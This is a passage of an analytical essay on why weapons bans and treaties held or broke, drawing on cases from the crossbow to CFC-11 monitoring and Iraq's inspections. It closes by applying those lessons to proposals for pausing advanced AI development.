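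Laboratories are much harder to check, because making a germ weapon and making a vaccine can look alike from outside and sometimes from inside. The best evidence came from people who had worked on the weapons programmes, but a government can't count on an insider coming forward. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked on the Soviet programme, didn't leave the country until 17 years after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

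### After detection, what?

In January 1961, seven months before the Soviet Union ended the test moratorium, Fred Ikle published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were then putting most of their effort into the technical problem of spotting hidden tests. Roberts quotes Ikle's warning that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

Ikle, who later ran the American arms control agency, thought the usual military response to a violation was too weak to deter anyone. If the injured country only restores the balance that would have existed without a treaty, a cheat that gets caught is no worse off than if it had never signed, and one that escapes notice gains an advantage. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country has to threaten to go further, by spending more on defence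 and accepting the risk of a faster arms race. The threat is hard to believe because the injured country would have to bear the expense and the risk itself.

The United States resumed its own nuclear tests in 1961, and in 2019 it left the treaty that barred it from building the type of missile Russia had built. Both responses were of the weaker kind, because they reduced the violator's lead but did not leave the violator clearly worse off than it would have been without an agreement.

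Even restoring the balance may be impossible if the injured country does not want the weapon. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to answer Russian germ weapons by rebuilding an arsenal it had given up in 1969. He also notes that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them, a problem Ikle did not foresee. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's bomb, nor did Iraq much interest East Asian governments. Writing in 2001, Roberts could find few cases where anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. Syria later fitted the same pattern, because inspectors could search it properly only after Assad's government fell.

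Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may be that the violator usually cares more than the enforcers do. This was true of Germany, Iraq and North Korea, three of their four cases. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il thought their rule depended on the outcome, while Britain and France were tired of policing Germany by 1927. Krasnoyarsk was the exception, because the United States cared about the radar at least as much as the Soviet Union did and kept up the pressure for longer.

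This seems broadly right, but it is hard to test. Historians mostly judge how much a government cared by what it did, so a government that gave up will always look as if it cared less. The Krasnoyarsk case was also easier because the missile-defence treaty had only two members, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious matter, and would probably not have held out for six years if they had been members.

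They recommend that governments list the most likely violations before signing a treaty and decide in advance how to respond. This would help even when the stakes are unequal. President Reagan's administration set up a "Red Team" in 1982 to imagine how the Soviet Union might cheat. In the timing test, such planning shortens the response time, R, which is often easier than detecting a secret programme sooner.

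### How much detection does a deal need?

Coe and Vaynman have a mathematical model that combines detection with its consequences. One state would like to arm, and a second state offers it concessions not to. In each period the first state can take the concessions and secretly try to arm anyway. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out immediately. If it fails, the second state may or may not notice. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

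δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols mean the following:

- δ (delta) is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. It is below 1 because people prefer benefits sooner.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the second state detects an attempt that has failed.
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning how much better off the two states are together than if the deal collapses and punishment follows.
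- k is the cost of one attempt.
- G is how much better off the first state is if it arms successfully than if it gets caught and punished.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from one attempt minus its cost. The left-hand side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose. That state loses its reward for complying if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows it cheated, or if the attempt fails and the other state notices.

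Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, S is 4, k is 0.2 and G is 8. The right-hand side is 0.56 and the left-hand side is 0.38 + 3.42τ, so the deal holds if τ is at least 0.053, or about 5% per period. The next table changes some of these numbers. All the numbers are invented, since nobody can measure G for a real weapon, but changing them shows what matters most.

| Situation | λ | S | G | Detection needed per period |
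|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.1 | 4 | 8 | 5% |
| Weapon worth more | 0.1 | 4 | 14 | 22% |
| Faster arming | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 18% |
| Milder punishment | 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 11% |
| Almost no punishment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | even 100% is not enough |

A deal can survive even when detection is poor. With a 5% chance of detection per period, a state that kept trying would get its weapon before anyone caught it about two times in three. Cheating would still leave it worse off than complying, because the weapon is worth only twice as much as the reward for going without it, and each attempt costs something.

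The last two rows show Ikle's argument in numbers. A milder punishment leaves a cheat better off after it gets caught, which lowers S and G by the same amount if the punishing state does no better or worse than before. If getting caught does a cheat almost no harm, the deal fails even with perfect detection.

If outside observation is not good enough, the first state can let in inspectors to raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. In practice, inspectors also learn other things, which the inspecting state may use to attack. The deal then has to meet a second condition, which limits how much the inspections can improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict.

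In the example where G is 14, the two states divide one unit per period indefinitely, which is worth 20 today. A punished cheat ends up with 4 and a successful one with 18. Since S is 4, the inspecting state gets 12 if the deal collapses without inspections. By Coe and Vaynman's formula, no deal is possible if inspections raise the value of attacking above about 14.8. So the inspected state can reveal some of its secrets without ruling out a deal, but if proving its compliance would reveal too many, it will keep the inspectors out.

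In the model, the second state sometimes misses cheating but never reports cheating that isn't there. Real governments do raise false alarms, as the United States did over the size of Soviet underground tests and, with far worse consequences, over Iraq.

### Iraq disarmed but could not prove it

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The UN Security Council required him to give up his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, along with any missile that could fly 150 kilometres or more. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that he did, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. Both could go anywhere at any time. Sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

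The inspectors needed these powers. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the war, and American intelligence had underestimated its progress. After the war, Iraq submitted false declarations and hid equipment. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying uranium-enrichment machinery away from a military site. UNSCOM nevertheless supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

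That summer Iraq also destroyed many banned weapons without inspectors watching, possibly to hide how many it had once possessed. This was a serious mistake, because it destroyed most of the proof along with the weapons.

The germ-weapons programme stayed hidden longest. Inspectors learned that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. Five weeks later, in August, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large archive and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs. Coe and Vaynman attribute the programme's discovery to luck, since Kamel fled after a family dispute, but the inspectors had made progress by themselves before he left.

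Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. This was largely true, but the inspectors could not confirm it. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even though it seems to have had little left to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so because Saddam feared for his life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office, which had hidden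 the weapons programmes, was also responsible for his bodyguards. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies judged, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Iraq had fooled them before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them.

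In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Koch and colleagues consider the bombing counterproductive. Saddam kept inspectors out until November 2002, when he let in UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. It carried out about 700 inspections in less than four months and found no stockpiles, but could not account for large quantities of munitions and chemical agent that Iraq said it had destroyed. The invasion began in March 2003.

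Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not threatened Saddam, and that this would have prevented the war. Their account of his fears is convincing, but their claim about the war is too strong. By early 2003 inspectors had much better access, including to palaces, and the United States invaded anyway. They also argue that complete transparency was achievable because the Iraq Survey Group achieved it. But the Survey Group had an occupying army, captured files and imprisoned officials to question, and inspectors would have had none of these while Saddam ruled.

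The inspections succeeded on timing, since they uncovered and dismantled Iraq's programmes before it could rebuild a usable arsenal. Sanctions and military pressure also made a quick recovery unlikely. But the inspections did not convince a suspicious government that nothing remained. Records of the 1991 destruction would have helped with this far more than further searches of empty buildings.

### How the INF negotiators protected secrets

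Negotiators had reduced the danger of inspections a few years earlier. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile-related site at any time. Soviet officials refused because they thought the Americans would use the visits to study Soviet weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors could have entered factories that held secrets about stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

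In the second round, the Americans asked for intensive checks at a single missile factory. They designed a sensor for its exit that could detect banned missiles without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the armed forces but would not weaken them much. Both sides knew that some cheating could still escape notice, but accepted this to keep their other secrets.

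### The gas that showed up in the air

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out such gases, and by 2010 the ban on producing CFC-11 applied worldwide.

Countries report their own CFC-11 production under the Montreal Protocol, and according to those reports production had stopped. But CFC-11 lasts for decades in the air and spreads around the globe, so scientists can check total emissions without entering any country's territory. Two networks, one of them run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), measure the gas at 13 remote sites. Scientists know roughly how fast the atmosphere breaks it down, so they can calculate emissions from the measured concentrations.

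After 2010, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should have fallen faster each year, because only old foam and cooling equipment would still be leaking. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (May 2018) showed that emissions had risen despite the ban.

To find the source, scientists took readings from two stations in eastern Asia that sometimes catch plumes of polluted air, and used wind data to trace where the air had been. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that at least 40 to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The figures below come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

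| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–17 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Each world total could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes in either direction, but scientists are surer of the changes between years. From 2018 to 2019, CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000. Two related chemicals rose and fell in eastern China at about the same time. One is the raw material for CFC-11 and the other is usually a by-product of making it, which suggests that factories there were making new CFC-11 and the gas wasn't coming only from old foam.

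China's environment ministry disputed the findings, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, but it agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal producers. Nobody can prove that these measures caused the fall in emissions, but they probably caused much of it, because emissions dropped mainly in the provinces where they had risen, soon after scientists exposed the rise.

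The scientists caught the illegal production early enough to prevent a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery, but only after the producers had profited from it for about five years. NOAA estimates that the illegal production added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the stock held in foam and other products, from which it will leak slowly for years.

The response succeeded partly because the violators were companies that wanted a cheap ingredient. China's government lost little by stopping the trade, so it had much less at stake than Saddam did. The gas also escapes into the air when people make and use it, like debris from an atmospheric nuclear test, whereas a germ-weapons laboratory that works properly releases nothing.

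Air sampling has gaps too. Scientists never identified where the rest of the extra CFC-11 came from, because too few stations cover other regions. In November 2026, members of the Protocol discussed building more stations, especially in poorer countries, but could not agree on operating arrangements for potential host countries, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. They also considered HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the Protocol controls and that is more abundant in the air than countries' reports can explain. The members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked the treaty's scientific panel for more analysis. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

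### Fewer new treaties have inspectors

Most arms agreements have never had the kind of checking that Iraq faced. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a 2026 study for Uppsala University by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by their level of oversight. Agreements at the highest level let an independent body confirm what members say. Those at the next level rely on members' own reports, and those below that only let members raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all.

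The 40% figure makes arms control look more careless than it is, because it is based on a count of written provisions. That count doesn't distinguish treaties that had no inspectors because they needed none, such as the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, from those where governments wanted no checking or could not agree on any.

The trend is more worrying. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired. Wan and colleagues think verification requires both sides to trust each other at a time when both feel highly vulnerable, and that this time has passed.

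*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) gives a different explanation, in which uncertainty matters more than trust. When a rival gets a new leader or faces unrest at home, its opponents become less sure how it will behave. Governments that had relied on informal understandings then seek lightly monitored agreements as insurance. Governments that had always expected the rival to cheat may risk an agreement if it includes intensive verification.

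The INF Treaty fits her account better. When the United States signed it in 1987, it was still accusing the Soviet Union of violating the missile-defence treaty at Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet Union was still hiding its germ weapons. The two sides did not trust each other much, but the new Soviet leader was willing to let inspectors in.

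## What separates the bans that held from those that broke?

Bans have mostly held where breaking them offered little advantage, or where a rival could soon respond in kind. These two conditions seem to matter more than how many countries signed or how clearly the ban defined what was forbidden. The main writers on the subject broadly agree about the first condition but disagree about much else, and they draw on largely the same few cases.

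### Military value against horror

Scharre and Lamberth think governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, by which they mean needless suffering, harm to civilians, or the danger of upsetting a political or military balance. Military value usually outweighs horror. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet governments have banned gas and kept nuclear weapons, because no other weapon gives them the same power. When governments do want restraint, it also has to be practical, which requires a clear line, armed forces able to obey it, a way to see whether others comply, and preferably few countries whose agreement is essential. A treaty's legal status makes little or no difference.

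In their appendix, they judge 44 attempts at restraint, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives).

| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful | 16 |
| Generally or largely successful | 8 |
| Mixed or partial success | 5 |
| Successful for a time, then collapsed | 2 |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 4 |
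| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 24 at least largely succeeded. That count is probably too generous. Four of the successes kept weapons out of places where hardly anyone wanted to put them: the moon, the seabed, Antarctica and, for weapons of mass destruction, space. Another is the Tokugawa gun ban, for which Scharre and Lamberth rely on Perrin. The limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals also count as a success, but they ended when New START expired in February 2026. The ban on germ weapons is listed as "generally successful, with some exceptions", but one exception was the largest germ-weapons programme ever.

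The appendix is better evidence about which kinds of rule work. Results are known for 12 complete bans on using a weapon, and seven of those largely or fully worked. Four other rules let armed forces use a weapon, but not against certain targets or in certain ways. Three of those failed, and the fourth, on incendiary weapons, had mixed results. Once a war is under way, armed forces tend to start using the permitted weapon against forbidden targets.

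### Where Watts and Crootof differ

Scharre and Lamberth build on the work of two legal scholars. One of them, Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists six traits that affect whether governments will accept limits on a weapon: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely deployed it is, how treatable its wounds are, how much it disrupts the existing order, and how notorious it has become. Treatability explains why governments have banned fragments that X-rays can't detect, but not ordinary shrapnel, which military surgeons know how to find and remove.

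Watts is more pessimistic than Scharre and Lamberth about banning disruptive weapons. They count disruption as part of a weapon's horror, and so as a reason to want a ban. Watts agrees that powerful countries want such bans but finds that they almost never get them, presumably because other countries want weapons that threaten the powerful ones.

Watts also finds that governments will sometimes accept limits on how they use a widely deployed weapon when they won't accept a ban. He is mainly asking which rules governments will agree to, while Scharre and Lamberth are asking which ones armies obey, so his finding can be consistent with their appendix even though the two seem opposed. If both are right, governments tend to prefer the kind of rule that armies break in wartime.

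Crootof (2015) lists eight traits of successful bans and two that most failed bans share: the weapon was extremely effective, and nothing else at the time could do the same job. She gives a weapon's horror less weight than Scharre and Lamberth do. Nearly every campaign against a weapon claims that it causes needless suffering, so the claim does little to improve a ban's chances. Public campaigns can help, but she notes that decades of protest had not produced a ban on nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries adopted one, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. By Crootof's standard, a ban is hard to call successful if the countries that have the weapon stay out.

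Neither Watts nor Crootof treats verification as a separate factor. This is reasonable for weapons that armies use against each other, since the victims will notice a violation, but it is a serious omission for weapons that a country can build in secret.

### Can outsiders tell a weapon from a civilian product?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) focus on this problem in *Dual Use Deception*. Because almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, they ask how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. The first determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second matters because, if the technology is widespread, an inspector checking one weapon will learn a lot about others.

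| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | limits with little or no inspection (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | limits with intrusive inspection (nuclear fuel) | almost no agreements (biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons) |

They classified 24 weapons technologies this way. The most persuasive evidence comes from two that changed category. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet spacecraft and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972.

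Space weapons became harder to ban over time. In 1967, when each superpower could easily identify the other's satellites, they banned nuclear weapons in orbit. During the 1970s, armed forces came to depend on satellites, and civilian missions to space stations made docking in orbit more common. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. Hostility between the superpowers can't fully explain these failures, because the last round took place between 1987 and 1989, when they were letting inspectors into each other's missile bases under the INF Treaty.

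Vaynman and Volpe are better at explaining whether governments can reach an agreement than whether they keep it. They treat the Biological Weapons Convention as the one exception among the hardest technologies, and a flawed one, since governments signed it only by leaving out verification. They count anti-satellite weapons as a failure because nobody signed a treaty, while Scharre and Lamberth count them as a success and credit the superpowers with unspoken restraint. Calling this a success seems generous, because the Soviet Union repeatedly tested such weapons and an American missile destroyed a satellite in 1985.

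### The crossbow, the submarine and the blinding laser

The crossbow is an uncertain example of a failed weapons ban, though writers often cite it as proof that such bans are futile. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II condemned its use against Christians. Within decades the weapon was common across Europe, and some cities later made owning one a condition of citizenship. The usual explanation is that nobles hated the crossbow and commanders wanted it because it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight. But Watts mentions a commentary suggesting that the council was condemning bets on archery at tournaments, which would mean the ban had nothing to do with war. He doesn't claim to know which reading is correct. Scharre and Lamberth contrast the crossbow ban's failure with the success of the Tokugawa gun ban, but that example is also uncertain.

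The rules on submarines failed because crews could not obey them safely. A submarine was supposed to surface, warn a merchant ship and take care of its crew before sinking it. Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Germany tried this early in the First World War and found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In February 1917 Germany abandoned the rules altogether. It sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping that April, but the campaign helped bring the United States into the war, and Britain reduced its losses by sending ships in escorted convoys.

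Governments put much the same limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships into treaties in 1930 and 1936, then dropped them again in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. This is one of the largest military gains anyone has made by breaking such a rule, though the United States would very probably have won anyway. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have lasted longer. Britain sought one at the Washington conference of 1921–22 but couldn't get it.

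The ban on blinding lasers, the usual example of a ban that worked, has held, but armies gave up very little. In 1995 governments outlawed laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one. The United States was developing at least ten laser systems at the time, but Watts thinks these were mainly for disabling optical sensors. The ban also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and it doesn't cover blinding as a side effect of other military uses.

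### Why five European countries left the landmine treaty

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. By 2022 governments had destroyed or given up more than 53 million of these mines, though the United States, Russia and China had not joined. Scharre and Lamberth rated the treaty generally successful, but noted that Russia's neighbours might come to feel differently. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that five of these neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, have since left, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect last, on 20 February 2026. In March 2025 Lithuania also became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, describes threats that countries will buy more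 cluster munitions and that the weapons will spread.

The five countries withdrew openly, as the Ottawa treaty allows. Ukraine says it has only "suspended" the treaty while the war lasts. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reply that the treaty contains no such option.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made mines more valuable to neighbouring countries, although neither the mines nor the wording of the ban had changed. Russia had never accepted the ban, so their keeping it did not restrain the country they feared. What they have gained by withdrawing is still unknown, because nobody has attacked them. The risks to civilians are better documented. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, although that worldwide figure is weak evidence of the effect of five recent withdrawals.

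### Scoring the cases

The next table scores the main cases. "Value" means what a party could expect to gain by breaking the rule. "Distinct" and "widespread" are Vaynman and Volpe's two variables, and the scores for them mostly follow Vaynman and Volpe's classifications in the cases they classified.

| Restraint | Value | Clear line | Others could check | Distinct | Widespread | Who had to comply | Result |
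|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows, 1139 | high | yes | yes | no | yes | Christian rulers | ignored |
| Tokugawa guns, 1607 | low | partly | partly | no | partly | about 250 lords | mostly held |
| Versailles limits, 1919 | high | yes | yes | mostly | yes | Germany | broken |
| Battleship limits, 1922 | high | yes | mostly | yes | yes | 5 countries | held 14 years |
| Gas against enemies who had it, 1925 | some | yes | yes | no | in industry | major powers | held |
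| Gas against enemies without it, 1925 | some | yes | yes | no | in industry | major powers | often broken |
| Submarine attacks, 1930 | high | yes | yes | yes | yes | naval powers | broken in war |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | high | yes | mostly | yes | no | 3 countries | broken after 3 years |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | high | mostly | mostly | no | no | about 190 countries | mostly held |
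| Germ weapons, 1972 | low | no | no | no | yes | about 187 countries | broken by the Soviet Union |
| Missile defences, 1972 | some | partly | yes | yes | yes | 2 countries | held 30 years |
| Gene-splicing pause, 1974 | low | yes | no | no | no | a few laboratories | held |
| INF missiles, 1987 | some | yes | mostly | yes | yes | 2 countries | held about 20 years |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | some | yes | mostly | no | in industry | 193 countries | mostly held |
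| Blinding lasers, 1995 | low | yes | partly | yes | yes | armed forces | held |
| Landmines, 1997 | some, rising | yes | partly | yes | yes | over 160 countries | 5 countries left |
| Cloned children | low | yes | no | no | no | fertility clinics | no known breach |
| Edited babies | low | yes | no | no | no | fertility clinics | broken at least once |
| CFC-11 production, 2010 | some | yes | yes | partly | yes | nearly all countries | mostly held |
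| Gain-of-function pauses | unclear | no | partly | no | partly | funded laboratories | mostly held |

Neither clear wording nor the number of parties separates the bans that held from those that broke. Six of the seven rules that somebody ignored or broke were clearly worded, and the gain-of-function pauses, which were not, mostly held. The Versailles limits needed only one country to comply and the test moratorium only three, yet both broke, while nuclear weapons have spread to very few of the roughly 190 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

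A technology's value is a better predictor of whether a ban held. Four of the six high-value restraints broke, and four of the six low-value ones held. In both low-value failures, the gain went to people inside the country rather than the country as a whole. Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, and He Jiankui apparently wanted fame. Considering only a technology's value to a government overlooks people with motives like these.

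The two rows on gas are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. The weapon and the treaty were the same, but armies used gas mostly against enemies who could not respond with gas. James Morrow's much larger study of violations of the laws of war, covering 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, supports this. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Lamberth and Scharre quote his conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare". The battleship treaties also fit this pattern, since each navy expected to answer any cheating with ships of its own.

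These scores are rough because anyone who assigns them already knows how the cases ended, and can easily overrate a weapon that somebody went on to use. The published theories have the same weakness. Scharre and Lamberth's 44 attempts are not independent, because submarines and landmines each appear twice and one space treaty accounts for two successes. Watts and Crootof rely on many of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Vaynman and Volpe improved on this by trying to include every modern weapons technology, but they still had only 29 episodes, which they classified themselves.

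### Do bans work only on things nobody needs?

M. W. Royse made this objection in 1928. He observed that the Hague conferences had restricted expanding bullets and bombing from balloons but kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes. He concluded that governments restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness" (quoted in Crootof). The history of the balloon ban supports him. Governments accepted it for five years in 1899, when balloons were very poor bombers. By the time they renewed it in 1907, aeroplanes were flying, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal.

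Royse was right about a large part of the record, as Lamberth and Scharre concede. But gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because soldiers in masks see badly, breathe with difficulty and shoot less accurately. Nuclear weapons are a stronger counterexample. More than 20 countries considered or started a weapons programme and have no arsenal today, and none of them can have doubted that the bomb worked.

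A defender of Royse could reply that many of these countries did not need a bomb because they had American protection, which is true of several. But this reply changes the claim from "bans work only on useless weapons" to "bans work when breaking them isn't worthwhile". Governments can influence whether breaking a ban is worthwhile by protecting countries that comply, threatening those that don't, or keeping the means to retaliate.

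### Nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials

Civilian technology offers a cleaner test because fear of an enemy's response isn't a factor. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by researcher Jeffrey Heninger in which people held back from technologies that appeared to be worth billions or trillions of dollars.

Nuclear power is the strongest example of restraint that held even though the technology was valuable. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. In the United States, according to Heninger, safety regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Forgoing nuclear power has cost some countries tens of billions of dollars a year, and pollution from the fuels they used instead has killed thousands of people. France gets most of its electricity from reactors,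 so Italians and Germans could see that the technology worked. The main weakness of the example is that both countries had other sources of electricity, including imports, which fits Crootof's point about alternatives.

This case also suggests that cause and effect in Royse's argument can be reversed. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction, because builders were learning. Public opposition and regulation then slowed construction, which slowed the learning, and nuclear power stayed expensive. Giving up the technology is part of the reason it isn't competitive today, though someone looking at it now might conclude that it never was.

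Geoengineering is much weaker evidence, because a government loses little by waiting to use it. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent $1–10 trillion a year of damage from global warming by mid-century, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year, but those benefits lie mostly in the future and the particles would act within months or years. The lack of research is harder to explain this way, and opposition from scientists and activists seems to have caused much of it. That taboo was fragile, though. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

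In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had already won approval. Ethics boards have good reason to be cautious, since people will blame them if a volunteer dies but not if a vaccine arrives late. This restraint did society serious harm, but it may not have required anyone to resist much temptation. Pfizer and Moderna could sell every dose they made either way, so most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine would have gone to other people.

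AI Impacts considers the question of who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt all three cases. The sample is also tiny. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last edited in October 2023, lists only these three as investigated and 11 more, from airships to fracking, as plausible. The list includes only cases where somebody held back, so it can't show how often people give in to the incentive.

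## What do these cases imply for a pause on advanced AI?

A pause on advanced AI would share several features with the bans that failed. The technology is extremely valuable, civilians and armed forces use the same systems, and a violator might gain an advantage that rivals could not reverse. But the strongest models need enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a germ-weapons laboratory. Whether a pause could hold depends largely on how long a violator would need to catch up and how quickly others could respond.

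### What people are proposing

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. The forecasters who wrote it call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies keep training stronger models for some years, but only in data centres that both governments can audit, and below a ceiling that both raise at the same rate. In 2035 they pause at about the level of top human experts, and they resume in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

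*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter treaty, which might last for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. A run on 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

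The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, after three years a training run at the legal limit could achieve what had once taken about 27 times as much computation.

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason magazine reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law. Casar also wants a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

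The American and Chinese governments have agreed to far less, and none of their commitments limits what anyone may train. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America, but neither government put this in writing.

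### The precedents each side chooses

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite German rearmament and Soviet cheating. They expect that China would sign an agreement and break it, while American courts would force American companies to comply. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, because some of what countries learned from it went into weapons programmes.

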